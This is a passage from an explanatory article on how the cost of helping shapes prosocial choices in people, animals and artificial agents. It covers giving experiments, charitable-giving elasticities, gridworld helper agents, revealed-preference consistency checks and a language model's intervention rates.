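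Two choices are enough to find *A* and *r* only if the agent makes no mistakes. Otherwise, the experimenter looks for the values that best fit all the choices. Andreoni and Miller had only eight or eleven answers from each student, so they pooled students who had made similar choices. Their method also accounted for the fact that a share can't go below 0 or above 1.

### Three types of giver

Of the 176 students, 76 exactly followed one of three simple rules. Of these, 40 were selfish, 11 maximized the total payoff, and 25 always equalized the two payoffs. Economists call the equalizers' preferences Leontief and the total-maximizers' preferences perfect substitutes. Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the other 100 students to the rule closest to their choices, and fitted a CES function to each of the three groups.

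The table gives the size of each group and its estimated elasticity of substitution. The last two columns give the fitted functions' predictions of how many of 60 tokens the inexact followers of each rule would pass.

| Closest rule | Exact followers | Inexact followers | Elasticity of substitution (inexact) | Tokens passed at price 0.5 | Tokens passed at price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 40 | 43 | −2.64 | 8 | 1 |
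| Equal payoffs | 25 | 28.5 | −0.74 | 21 | 26 |
| Largest total | 11 | 28.5 | −3.02 | 37 | 5 |

The counts include half students because one student was equally close to two rules. When exact and inexact followers are combined, 47 percent of the students were closest to selfishness, 30 percent to equal payoffs and 22 percent to the largest total.

People with similarly large price elasticities can give very different amounts. At a price of 1, the fitted functions imply an elasticity of −2.56 for the nearly selfish students and −2.45 for those who nearly maximized the total, but the nearly selfish students would pass about 5 percent of their tokens and the others about 28 percent.

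The average elasticity of −1.3 doesn't describe any of these groups either, because it combines people who respond in different ways. At a price of 1, the students who nearly equalized payoffs had a price elasticity of −0.84, and the exact equalizers had an elasticity of −0.5.

A fitted function is useful if it predicts choices it was not fitted to. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Miller, people played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can give up money to benefit the other. They cooperated about 20 percent of the time. The types in the table imply a cooperation rate between 6 and 22 percent. This range is wide, but it correctly rules out both universal selfishness and widespread cooperation.

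Estimating the function separately for each person takes more choices per person. *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2016) estimated it for each of the 1,002 American adults who had divided money on 50 budgets. About 31 percent weighted themselves and the other person nearly equally, with *a* between 0.45 and 0.55, and 16 percent were selfish, with *a* above 0.95. Only 85 people exactly equalized payoffs at every price, and only two always maximized the total.

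About 58 percent of the adults had a ρ below 0, meaning they cared more about equality than about the total. Fisman and colleagues found in their earlier experiment that most of the Berkeley students cared more about the total, so the typical response to price depends on who takes part. Age, income, education and other personal characteristics explained only about 4 percent of the variation in ρ among the adults.

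The two parameters measure different things, and ρ seems to predict some behavior outside the experiment. Fisman and colleagues found that adults with a lower ρ were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012, controlling for demographic characteristics and state of residence, but they found no significant relationship between *a* and voting. ρ is hard to estimate for people who give almost nothing, because they rarely reveal how they would trade equality against the total payoff. The same problem would arise with an artificial agent that rarely helps.

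### Why counting tokens is misleading

On the two 40-token budgets, an agent that always equalizes payoffs passes 10 tokens when the price of giving is 1/3 and 30 when it is 3. This agent is perfectly consistent, so passing more tokens when giving becomes more expensive doesn't show that an agent fails to respond sensibly to cost.

The agent does respond to the price. The recipient gets 30 points in both cases only because the agent's income is 120 at the higher price and 40 at the lower one. With an income of 120 at both prices, the agent would give each person 90 points at a price of 1/3, and raising the price to 3 would reduce the recipient's payoff to 30, an elasticity of −0.5. The agent passes more tokens at the higher price because each token gives the recipient fewer points.

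Fifty-eight percent of the American adults would also fail the token test, because they have a ρ below 0 and so spend a larger share of the budget on the other person as the price rises. A better test holds income fixed and checks whether the other person receives less as the price rises. Any CES agent that gives something and has a ρ below 1 passes this test. An agent that ignores the token values and gives away a fixed share of its tokens also passes, so the experimenter still has to compare the elasticity with −1.

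### Tax relief and matching gifts

Outside the laboratory, governments and charities change the price of giving mainly through tax relief and matching. Tax relief works like a rebate. If a donor gives $100 and gets half of it back, the charity has $100 and the donor has paid $50. With a one-to-one match, the donor gives $50 and a sponsor adds another $50. In both cases the donor pays $0.50 for each dollar the charity receives, so the price of giving is 0.5. Someone who cares only about what they pay and what the charity receives should respond to both offers the same way.

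*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. The average price elasticity of the amount charities received was −1.75 (95 percent confidence interval −2.33 to −1.16). It was −2.44 for matches but only −0.73 for rebates.

A likely explanation is that donors mostly decide how large a check to write. Clochard and colleagues found no significant difference between how check size responded to matches and to rebates. Suppose a donor writes a $50 check whatever the offer. The charity gets $100 with a one-to-one match and $50 with a 50 percent rebate. If giving is measured by what the charity receives, the same check looks like a strong response to the match and no response to the rebate.

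The average elasticity for matching also depends on the formula. When a paper did not report an elasticity, Clochard and colleagues divided the proportional change in donations by the change in price from its normal level of 1. For the donor who writes a fixed check, a one-to-one match doubles the donation received and lowers the price by 0.5, so this formula gives 1/(−0.5) = −2. With logarithms, the same behavior gives −1. The average of −2.44 may therefore reflect behavior closer to writing an unchanged check than it seems to, and it isn't directly comparable with the −1.3 from the token experiment.

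The average also depends on which studies are included. Less precise studies tended to report stronger responses, which can happen if journals favor striking results. Correcting for this moved the average from −1.75 to −1.12. In an earlier version of the analysis, Clochard and colleagues used 151 estimates from 33 studies and got an average of −1.25. Results vary so much across studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from −4.27 to +0.78.

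UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* describes a review of replications, about 60 percent of which reached the same conclusion as the original study. The findings that held up include the effect of price and the advantage of matches over equivalent rebates, but the effect of tax relief was smaller than earlier studies had claimed.

Real tax changes are harder to interpret than experiments, because they usually change people's incomes along with the price of giving. Han, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2024), in *Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving*, studied an American reform that took effect in 2018. Taxpayers can either list their deductible expenses, including gifts to charity, or take a fixed standard deduction. For someone who lists expenses and pays a tax rate of 24 percent, giving $1 costs 76 cents. The reform raised the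 standard deduction for married couples from $12,700 to $24,000. About 20 percent of taxpayers stopped listing their expenses, so giving $1 now cost them the full $1.

Han and colleagues followed 4,232 people and compared those who should have switched because of the reform with those who should not have. People who switched gave about $880 a year less, which implies an elasticity of −0.8. About a fifth of the drop came from people who had made their 2018 gifts before the price rose. Without this shift in timing, the elasticity was −0.6.

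The income effect explains much of the variation between households. A couple with deductible expenses far below $24,000 lost the tax incentive to give, but also gained a larger deduction without spending anything. Couples who had deducted between $10,000 and $20,000 did not reduce their giving on average. For those who had deducted between $20,000 and $30,000, the new deduction roughly replaced the old one, so the price of giving rose with little change in income. These couples cut their giving sharply. Han and colleagues estimate their compensated elasticity at −2.6, but the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.

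The response also varied by cause, as gifts to religious congregations barely changed while gifts to other charities fell. Han and colleagues note that more than 100 papers over half a century have reached conflicting conclusions about how donors respond, and suggest that there may be no single elasticity.

A deductible gift reduces the donor's taxes, so it also leaves less money for whatever those taxes fund. Karol, Listo and Uler find that the elasticity of giving with respect to its tax price changes from negative to positive when donors place a high enough priority on the cause their taxes support.

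Researchers sometimes define "price" differently. *Are Donors Sensitive to the Price of Giving?* (Hung, Lu and Hung, 2026) includes a charity's spending on fundraising and administration in the price. If a charity spends 20 percent of its donations this way, $1 of actual help costs a donor $1.25 before tax. Across 386 results from 52 studies, the paper found that a higher price generally went with lower donations, although some of the studies found the opposite.

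This disagreement makes it hard to forecast the effect of a new tax law. NonProfit PRO's *Tax changes could bring more donors but less charitable giving* reports an Indiana University estimate that recent American tax changes will reduce giving by about $5.7 billion a year. The reduction could range from $2.5 billion to $11.7 billion, depending on how donors respond.

### Comparing an artificial agent with people

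An experimenter could give an artificial agent the same 50 budgets that people faced, fit a CES function to its choices, and compare its *a* and ρ with theirs. This would show, for example, whether the agent is more selfish than most people, or more willing to accept inequality for a larger total. An elasticity of exactly −1 at every price would mean that the agent spends a fixed share of its budget on giving. Some people choose to do this, but an agent could also do it because it ignores the token values, so the experimenter would need to check whether it reads them.

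The comparison is fair only if the conditions are similar. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 percent of their tokens when the price was 1, but people gave only 9 and 15 percent in two experiments by other researchers that kept choices anonymous more strictly. If test conditions can halve what people give, an experimenter who changes the wording or the stakes for an artificial agent can't attribute every difference from the human results to the agent. The estimates from charitable giving are even less suitable for direct comparison, because they also reflect taxes, donors' incomes and the choice of charity.

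None of these figures makes a good target for training. A developer who aimed for an elasticity of −1.3 would be copying the average of a mixed group of students, many of whom gave nothing. An agent could also reach that figure while giving very little, since elasticity measures how giving changes with its price, not how much the agent gives. Published estimates for charitable giving would support almost any target between −0.6 and −2.6.

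## Whether a good helper should be less sensitive to cost

Asking how strongly a helper should respond to cost presupposes that it should respond at all, which economists usually take for granted. They hold that a sensible helper gives a stable weight to the other's welfare and stops helping when the cost to itself exceeds the other's gain multiplied by that weight.

Mao and colleagues argue that an agent that helps because it is the right thing to do should keep helping as the cost rises. They propose two criteria for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another. It must be less sensitive to cost than the other agent when it does something morally relevant, such as helping, and it must still adapt to cost when it does something morally neutral, such as gathering its own food. The second criterion excludes an agent that ignores costs of every kind. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell,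 Kilov and Lazar raise a related worry that tests of language models' moral competence focus too much on whether the models' verdicts match people's.

Suppose the developers of the helper in the lever example wanted it to have a welfare weight of 0.7, but it gives up 9 points to free the partner, who gains 10. An economist would say it helps too much. By Mao and colleagues' first criterion, it behaves better than a helper that gives up at most 7 points.

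### Effort and habit in animals

The idea of measuring motivation by raising the cost of a reward comes from animal research. In one standard procedure, a rat presses a lever for food, and each reward takes more presses than the one before. The number of presses at which the rat gives up is its break point. Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, describe the presses as the price of the food.

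They also warn that a break point depends on more than how much the rat values the food. Raising the lever lowers the break point because each press becomes harder. Rats also press much less when ordinary chow is freely available in the cage. A helper's break point will likewise depend on what else it could be doing. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* adds that break points for different rewards are not comparable, which is a problem for comparing an agent's persistence in helping with its persistence in something else.

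Other experiments show how to find out why an animal stopped. One arm of a two-armed maze has four food pellets behind a barrier, and the other has two pellets and no barrier. Rats given drugs that reduce dopamine activity choose the two pellets more often than untreated rats do. When the experimenters remove the barrier, the treated rats choose the four pellets, so they still prefer more food. When the arm without a barrier is empty, they climb the barrier, so they are still able to. The drugs therefore change how much work the rats will do for two extra pellets. In a similar task, called effort discounting, a rat can press a lever once for two pellets or press 2, 5, 10 or 20 times for four.

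Persistence can also come from habit, which psychologists detect by making the reward less valuable. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavor of a nutritional drink. Before the test, they had 45 minutes to drink either that flavor or another one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, so their pressing depended on the value of the drink. If a mouse presses just as much after filling up on that flavor, psychologists infer that it is acting out of habit.

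This inference can fail if the procedure doesn't reduce the reward's value enough, because deliberate actions then look like habits, according to Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) in *The evaluation of devaluation*. The effect of long training is also uncertain. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes experiments in which overtrained animals became insensitive to the reward's loss of value, but *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many other studies even extensive training did not produce a habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, argue that experimenters should also look for positive evidence of habit by testing whether a particular stimulus triggers the response.

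The equivalent test for helping is to take away the other's need for help. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behavior, describes rats that had learned to free a cagemate from a tube and kept opening it just as often and as quickly when it was empty. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, tested 14 rats that had first learned to open the door for food. These rats did open it more often and sooner for a cagemate than for an empty tube, though less often than for food. This doesn't show that the rats wanted to help, since they may have wanted company, and Blystad and colleagues simply call the behavior "door opening."

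### Tall and short fruit-pickers

Mao and colleagues tested their idea on simulated agents, one tall and one short, that gather fruit in a gridworld. The tall agent can eat red or yellow fruit, but the short one can eat only yellow. Some of the yellow fruit is too high for the short agent, which can't tell in advance which plants it can pick from. Mao and colleagues counted it as help when the short agent tried and failed to take a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it.

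To vary the cost of helping, they put a desert between the red fruit below and the yellow fruit above. The tall agent can't eat while it crosses, so a wider desert makes it go longer without food on the detour.

The agents trained on deserts of size 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15, and were tested on sizes 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. Except at size 0, the test costs were therefore new to them, and the three widest deserts were wider than any in training. The agents had a memory and had trained on many different costs, so Mao and colleagues expected them to adapt to the new ones.

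The short agent's only reward was for eating. The tall agent's reward at each step was

fruit eaten − *β* × max(tall agent's recent total − short agent's recent total, 0).

Each recent total is a running sum of the fruit an agent has eaten. At every step, the total shrinks to 97.5 percent of its value, and then any new fruit is added. The second term penalizes an agent for being ahead. Mao and colleagues took this penalty from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, who compare it to guilt. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) is the paper in which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues adapted an economic model of fairness for learning agents. Their version also had a penalty for being behind, which they compare to envy, but Mao and colleagues left it out.

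Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents. Agent A had a *β* of 0.75, agent B 0.5 and agent C 0.25. As the desert widened, all three helped less. Agent A consistently helped more than agent B, and agent C stopped helping once there was a cost.

On the first criterion, agent A did best and agent C worst. But Mao and colleagues had not run the comparison with neutral behavior that their second criterion requires, and they say they cannot yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. The agents might just be inflexible. Mao and colleagues doubted that a tall agent would notice if the short agent were gone and change its behavior. Their summary of a later workshop version reports the same result for helping and does not mention a neutral comparison.

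### What the reward formula predicts

The economic view predicts the same ranking. To see why, take a single choice in which the tall agent is ahead and ignore the running totals. Its reward is

own payoff − *β* × (own payoff − other's payoff) = (1 − *β*) × own payoff + *β* × other's payoff.

Dividing by 1 − *β* gives the formula for a welfare weight, with *w* = *β*/(1 − *β*). The weights are 3 for agent A, 1 for agent B and 1/3 for agent C. Three agents that weighed costs exactly as economists describe would therefore finish in the order that Mao and colleagues observed. The order alone is no evidence that agent A had a different kind of motivation.

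The numbers 3, 1 and 1/3 are only a rough guide to how the agents should behave. Because the totals fade slowly, each fruit counts toward the penalty repeatedly, in amounts (1 + 0.975 + 0.975² and so on) that add up to 40. If the tall agent stayed ahead and cared about later rewards as much as immediate ones, eating one fruit would earn it 1 point and eventually add 40*β* to its penalty, which is 10 points even for agent C. Reinforcement learning normally gives later rewards less weight, which makes the total penalty smaller, but the repeated counting may still explain why a small coefficient can have a large effect. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a *β* of only 0.05, combined with a large penalty for being behind.

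The formula also rewards a tall agent for eating less, which reduces the penalty but does nothing for the short agent. When the short agent is level or ahead, the penalty disappears and the tall agent has no reason to help, however little it would give up by helping. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) proposes correcting rewards of this kind for games where players have unequal roles, as the tall and short agents do.

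### Level and slope

"Less sensitive to cost" can mean that an agent has a higher break point, the cost at which it stops helping, or that its helping falls more gradually as the cost rises. A higher weight on the recipient's welfare raises the break point, but the agent still responds to cost.

The difference is easiest to see with agents that sometimes make mistakes. Suppose an agent's probability of helping is

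1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (break point − cost))),

so that it helps half the time when the cost equals its break point. The number *s* says how sharply its behavior changes around that point. The table shows three invented agents, in a setting where the other always gains 10 points.

| Cost of helping | Weight 0.5, *s* = 0.5 | Weight 0.9, *s* = 0.5 | Weight 0.5, *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 97% | 57% |
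| 6 | 38% | 82% | 48% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 38% |
| 14 | 1% | 8% | 29% |

The first two agents respond to cost in the same way, except that the second does so at costs 4 points higher. If the experimenter tested only costs of 2 and 6, the second agent would look much less sensitive, because its helping would fall by 15 percentage points, compared with 44 for the first. The third agent cares no more about the recipient than the first does, but its choices are erratic, and at a cost of 14 it helps more often than either of the others. An experimenter who looked for persistence at high cost would therefore rank it first.

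An experimenter can separate level from slope by testing enough costs to see each agent go from nearly always helping to nearly never helping, then estimating the break point and *s* separately. Mao and colleagues' ranking is mainly about level. It shows who helped more at each width, which a difference in level alone could produce.

Level and slope can differ in animals too. Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012), in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor*, let 14 rats pull a tray that brought an oat flake to a neighbor, and varied the resistance from 1 to 5 newtons. The rats pulled more for neighbors that had previously fed them, a difference in level. They pulled less for both kinds of neighbor as the resistance rose, but Schneeberger and colleagues report a steeper drop for neighbors that had not fed them, a difference in slope.

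The rats apparently took the effort of pulling into account before they felt it. They had learned to recognize a visual sign for each level of resistance, and when the neighbor had not fed them, they waited longer before their first pull if the sign meant a heavier tray. So weakness alone probably doesn't explain why they pulled the heavier tray less often.

### What else changes when the desert gets wider

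Mao and colleagues counted acts of help per episode. That count could fall in a wider desert even if the tall agent were just as willing to help, because crossing takes time. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each act of help takes 10 steps plus a crossing in each direction. With no desert, an agent that did nothing but help could do it 100 times. With a desert 20 cells wide, each act would take 50 steps, so the agent could help only 20 times, a drop of 80 percent caused by the layout alone. It would be better to divide the count by the number of times the agent could have helped.

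The cost of each act of help is also uncertain. The tall agent can eat yellow fruit, so it could cross the desert once, stay on the far side, feed itself there and help many times. The cost per act therefore depends on both the width of the desert, which sets the cost of a crossing, and how long the agent stays.

A wider desert also changes what the tall agent sees, because its view extends only nine cells ahead. If the desert's size is its width in cells, then at sizes of about nine or more, a tall agent at the edge of the red patch can't see the yellow patch or a short agent failing to reach a fruit there. It might stop helping because it no longer sees anyone in need, or because it has learned to stay put when it sees only sand ahead. Either behavior would look like a response to the cost of helping.

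The short agent may have affected the result too. Helping begins when the short agent tries and fails to pick a fruit, and the short agents learned alongside the tall ones. A short agent whose partner rarely helped would have had little reason to keep trying for fruit it couldn't reach, so its partner would have had fewer chances to help.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a public collection of games for testing groups of agents, includes Daycare, a version of the fruit game that would remove this difference. It comes with a ready-made child that keeps trying to pick the fruit it wants, so every tall agent could face the same partner. But Daycare gives the parent a selfish reason to help. If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum for 100 steps, and the parent gets no reward until the tantrum ends. An experimenter would need to switch this rule off before treating the parent's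 help as a sacrifice.

### Comparing help with neutral behavior

A neutral comparison shows how the agent treats costs in general. It works best if the action and its cost stay the same and only the beneficiary changes. Schneeberger and colleagues made this comparison by also letting their rats pull the tray for themselves. The rats pulled much more often and started sooner when the food was for themselves, so they valued the neighbor's oat flake less than their own.

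Experiments with people have used the same design. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants could click boxes on a screen to earn money for themselves or someone else. Their willingness fell as the work increased, and it fell more when the money went to someone else. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* also found that effort deterred people more when another person benefited.

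In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no such gap when the benefit was relief from pain. Fifty participants chose between resting, which meant six electric shocks, and squeezing a handle to reduce the number to between one and five. The required force ranged from 40 to 80 percent of their maximum. In half the trials the shocks were for the participant, and in the other half they were supposedly for a stranger, who never received any. Participants chose to squeeze in 67 percent of the trials for themselves and 71 percent of those for the stranger, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

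Massaccesi and colleagues also estimated how many shocks the effort had to prevent to be worthwhile. In their chosen model, squeezing is as bad as *κ* × level² shocks, where the level runs from 1 to 5. The average *κ* was 0.19 when participants were sparing themselves and 0.17 when they were sparing the stranger. At the hardest level, this makes the effort as bad as 4.75 of the participant's own shocks or 4.25 of the stranger's. In economists' terms, participants gave the stranger's shocks a weight of about 1 relative to their own.

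The participants responded to cost, but this doesn't seem like a moral failing, since they treated a stranger's pain about as seriously as their own. Mao and colleagues' first criterion has no upper limit, so someone who squeezed at full force to spare the stranger a single shock would score better on it, even if they would never do the same for themselves.

The neutral comparison also misses habits that are limited to helping. An agent might gather its own food efficiently but always hand over a fruit when it sees the short agent fail to reach one, and it would still meet both criteria. The experimenter could detect such a habit by borrowing from the habit experiments and letting the short agent eat its fill first. If fruit is then worthless to the short agent and the tall one still makes the trip, it is not responding to the short agent's need.

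### Duties that seem to have no price

The case for persistence is more convincing when the helper has a duty. A promise is useful because the other person can rely on it even if keeping it becomes harder than expected. If you promise to drive a friend to the hospital but reconsider every time the traffic gets worse, your friend can't rely much on your promise. Rescue seems similar. Someone who would ruin $50 shoes but not $500 ones to pull a child out of a pond seems to have missed what matters. Most people also don't think a high enough payment makes it acceptable to injure a stranger.

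In these cases a duty seems to rule some options out, rather than being weighed against the cost. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and Jahn (2024) propose a reinforcement learning agent with this kind of constraint. One module works out the agent's obligations from a set of reasons and blocks actions that would violate those obligations. The agent then pursues reward using only the remaining actions, however much reward a blocked action would bring. Their example is a bridge where the agent may come across a person drowning, a person crossing or both. When both are present the obligations can conflict, so the reasons also need an order of priority, which a human judge can correct case by case.

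*When it's not easy to do the right thing* (2023) reports that children and adults treat obligations as directly motivating people to act. They consider the cost of a moral act when judging how much praise it deserves, but they don't infer that someone who bears that cost must have a moral desire. This makes it harder to infer motives from cost, because a person may bear the same cost out of concern for the other person or simply because they think they have to.

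Some moral theories make our duties depend on cost. Pogge (2012) explains in an answer on the website AskPhilosophers that theories that tell us to bring about the best outcome count the cost to everyone affected, including the person acting. On such theories, one shouldn't try to help a stranger if the cost to the helper or to third parties is large enough.

Even people who reject those theories have to deal with limited time and resources. Suppose a helper has 90 steps left. Freeing one trapped partner would take all 90, and freeing each of three others would take 30. A helper that ignores cost and frees the first partner it sees may leave three others trapped. To avoid this, a helper needs to compare costs even if it gives no weight to its own payoff. This argument supports giving up one rescue to make others possible, but not giving up a rescue to spare the helper inconvenience, which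 is the cost that Mao and colleagues wanted to raise.

The duty not to harm is less vulnerable to this argument, because an agent can usually avoid harming any number of people at once. Risk is still a difficulty, because driving a car carries some chance of injuring someone, and a duty that forbade any chance of harm would forbid driving. Anyone who thinks driving is acceptable has to say how much risk is too much, and the answer will probably depend on what the trip is for.

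Some animals avoid harming others only if they don't have to give up too much. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes an experiment in which rats avoided a lever that gave a neighbor a shock. They avoided it less when it delivered three pellets and the harmless lever delivered one. This result describes how rats behave and doesn't establish what a good agent should do.

A duty to help and a very large weight on the recipient's welfare can produce the same choices. If an agent helps at every cost in the experiment, a weight of, say, 100 could explain its choices. Raising the cost further may not be practical, but the experimenter can reduce the benefit instead. If the recipient gains only 0.01 points, an agent with a weight of 100 stops helping when the cost exceeds 1, while an agent that has promised to help continues until the recipient releases it from the promise.

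### Criteria that both sides could accept

For help that nobody has promised, the two sides could agree on a good deal:

- The agent stops helping when the other no longer needs it.
- If there are two ways to give the same help, the agent takes the cheaper one. Someone who would rescue a partner at any cost still has no reason to walk eight steps to a lever when another lever two steps away does the same job.
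- At the same cost, the agent is at least as willing to help when the other gains more.
- The agent adapts to cost when only its own payoff is at stake.
- When it can't help everyone, it takes into account how much help its time would provide elsewhere.

An agent can meet all of these and still have any break point, or none within the range of the experiment. The two sides still disagree about the break point. For an economist, the right one follows from the weight the agent is supposed to give the other, and helping beyond it is as much an error as stopping too soon. Mao and colleagues' criteria set no such point, so more persistence always counts in an agent's favor.

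Developers could decide how sensitive to cost a helper should be separately for each kind of help. They might want a household robot to weigh its owner's convenience against its other work, but to respond when its owner falls no matter which chores it has to abandon. An experimenter would then look for a break point in the first case and treat a break point in the second as a fault.

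## Setting a cost of helping for an artificial agent

To find an agent's break point, an experimenter has to know what each act of help costs the agent. In a simulated world, the experimenter can calculate this from the map and the rewards. It is much harder to determine for a language model, because it isn't obvious what the model has to lose.

### Computing the cost from the map

In a gridworld, the cost of helping is the highest return (sum of rewards) the helper can get without helping, minus the highest return it can get when it helps. This calculation excludes the partner's points, because including them would make helping seem to have no cost whenever the partner gained a lot.

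Suppose the goal in the lever example is worth 50 points.

1. Find the shortest route from the start to the goal that doesn't touch the lever. It takes 8 steps, so the return is 50 − 8 = 42.
2. Find the shortest route from the start to the lever and the shortest route from there to the goal. If these take 5 and 7 steps, the return is 50 − 12 = 38.
3. Subtract the second return from the first. Helping costs 4 points.

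A program can find these routes by breadth-first search, which marks every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. If the map contains other rewards, or if moves sometimes fail, the experimenter needs a more general planning method, such as value iteration. It repeatedly updates each cell's value from those of its neighbors until the values barely change. The experimenter runs the planner once with the lever's cell blocked and once with a rule that the goal gives no reward until the helper has pulled the lever.

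The distance to the lever is a poor substitute for this calculation. If the lever is six steps away on a shortest route to the goal, the cost of helping is zero, but if it is two steps away in the opposite direction, the cost is 4 points. The cost is negative when the only short route runs through the lever's cell, because avoiding the lever then takes longer than pulling it. Pulling the lever in that case is not evidence of a prosocial preference, since a purely self-interested agent would pull it too.

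Giving later rewards less weight also changes the cost of helping. If the learning algorithm multiplies a reward on the *n*th move by 0.99^*n*, the detour costs the helper about 5.4 points instead of 4, mostly because it delays the 50 points at the goal. An experimenter who ignored this would expect the agent to help at some costs where it had been trained not to.

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* applies a simpler version of the idea to language models in a simulated grid. The 2025 paper classifies each move by whether it raises, lowers or doesn't change the mover's utility and the whole system's utility. Moves that raise the system's utility without lowering the mover's count as costless altruism, and moves that raise the system's utility but lower the mover's count as sacrifice. This classification doesn't measure how much utility the mover gives up.

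### Dividing steps between two harvests

To run a full GARP test, the experimenter needs a task in which the agent can choose how much to give. One way is to let the helper divide 60 steps of work between its own field and its partner's. If a step yields 2 points in the helper's field and 1 point in the partner's, the possible payoffs lie on the line

own payoff + 2 × other's payoff = 120.

This is one of Andreoni and Miller's budgets, with steps instead of tokens. Changing the yields changes the price of giving, so the experimenter can present 50 different budgets and compute the CCEI.

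The line stays straight only if walking takes no time and the fields don't run out. Suppose the partner's field is ten steps away and the helper ends its day there. If the helper stays at home, the payoffs are (120, 0). If it crosses, it has 50 steps of work left, so the payoffs lie on the line own payoff + 2 × other's payoff = 100. The helper now gives up 22 points to provide the first point of help and 2 for each further point. An agent that would give a third of its steps if the fields were side by side might refuse to cross at all.

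The simplest solution is to put the fields next to each other and let plants regrow immediately. If that would spoil the task, the experimenter can still test consistency, because *Afriat's theorem for general budget sets* (Forges and Minelli, 2009) extends the theorem to budgets with curved boundaries and gaps.

### A consistency check for yes-or-no help

A lever gives the helper only two choices, pulling it or walking on, so only two payoff pairs are available. *Revealed Altruism* (Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj, 2009) discusses a similar case, the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The paper doesn't count the responder's two options as a budget, because the responder can't choose anything between them.

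Consistency still has a clear meaning. Suppose a helper ends an episode with 40 points if it doesn't help, and its partner gains 10 points if it does. Each extra step costs half a point, so detours of 10 and 6 steps cost 5 and 3 points. The helper pulls the lever when helping costs 5 but refuses when it costs 3. These choices reveal that

- (35, 10) is at least as good as (40, 0), because the helper chose it at a cost of 5.
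- (40, 0) is at least as good as (37, 10), because the helper chose it at a cost of 3.

Together they imply that (35, 10) is at least as good as (37, 10). But the partner gets 10 points either way, and the helper gets 2 more in the second case. If the helper prefers more points for itself, the choices form a cycle, called a reversal, that no utility function can explain. The argument doesn't depend on how the helper feels about its partner, so it applies to a spiteful agent as well as a kind one.

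Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2017) give the general theory behind such checks in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. They prove a version of Afriat's theorem that applies beyond the usual setting of a shopper with a budget and lets the experimenter specify what counts as "better."

The payoff from not helping has to be the same in both scenes. Suppose that without helping, the helper would have had 40 points in the scene where the cost was 5, but only 10 in the scene where the cost was 3. It helped in the first scene, choosing (35, 10) over (40, 0), but not in the second, choosing (10, 0) over (7, 10). An agent that protects its points more when it has few of them could sensibly make both choices. In a gridworld, the experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the direct route the same and moving only the lever.

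With one choice at each of five costs, an agent has 32 possible patterns of answers, and six of them contain no reversal. An agent that chooses by coin flip therefore passes about 19 percent of the time, and testing at more costs lowers that rate.

### The response curve

A trained agent rarely makes the same choice every time, so a few reversals don't prove that it has no stable preference. The experimenter can instead repeat each scene and estimate how the probability of helping depends on the cost *c* and the partner's gain *b*:

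P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*wb* − *c*)/*t*))

This is the curve from the earlier example of the three invented agents, with the break point written as the welfare weight *w* times *b* and the sharpness *s* as 1/*t*.

The noise *t*, measured in points, is how unpredictable the agent's choices are near the break point. For an agent with *w* = 0.7, *b* = 10 and *t* = 1, the break point is 7 and the curve gives these probabilities:

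| Cost of helping | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of helping | 99% | 95% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

This agent has a 27 percent chance of refusing at a cost of 6 and the same chance of helping at 8, so a pair of scenes with these costs will produce a reversal about 7 percent of the time. A reversal between costs of 2 and 12 should happen only about once in 22,000 pairs. If an agent makes reversals as often between distant costs as between neighboring ones, a stable weight with some noise describes its behavior poorly.

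The experimenter can estimate *t* and *w* by fitting a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The coefficient on cost is −1/*t* and the coefficient on the partner's gain is *w*/*t*. If these coefficients are −0.5 and 0.35, then *t* is 2 and *w* is 0.7.

The partner's gain has to vary as well. If it is always 10, a break point of 7 could come from a weight of 0.7 or from a rule of spending up to 7 points on any request. Doubling the gain to 20 distinguishes the two, because the break point would rise to 14 under the weight but stay at 7 under the rule. An agent could also combine a weight with a fixed value for helping. For example, break points of 9 at the original gain and 12 at the doubled gain would fit a weight of 0.3 plus 6 points for helping, regardless of how much the partner gains.

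*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured a response curve for the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The model reviewed a conversation in which one AI agent insulted another that was doing competent work. It could let the conversation continue or intervene, and its instructions stated how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened. The model always intervened when that number was 0 or 1, but did so only 68 percent of the time at 10, 48 percent at 30 and 18 percent at 200.

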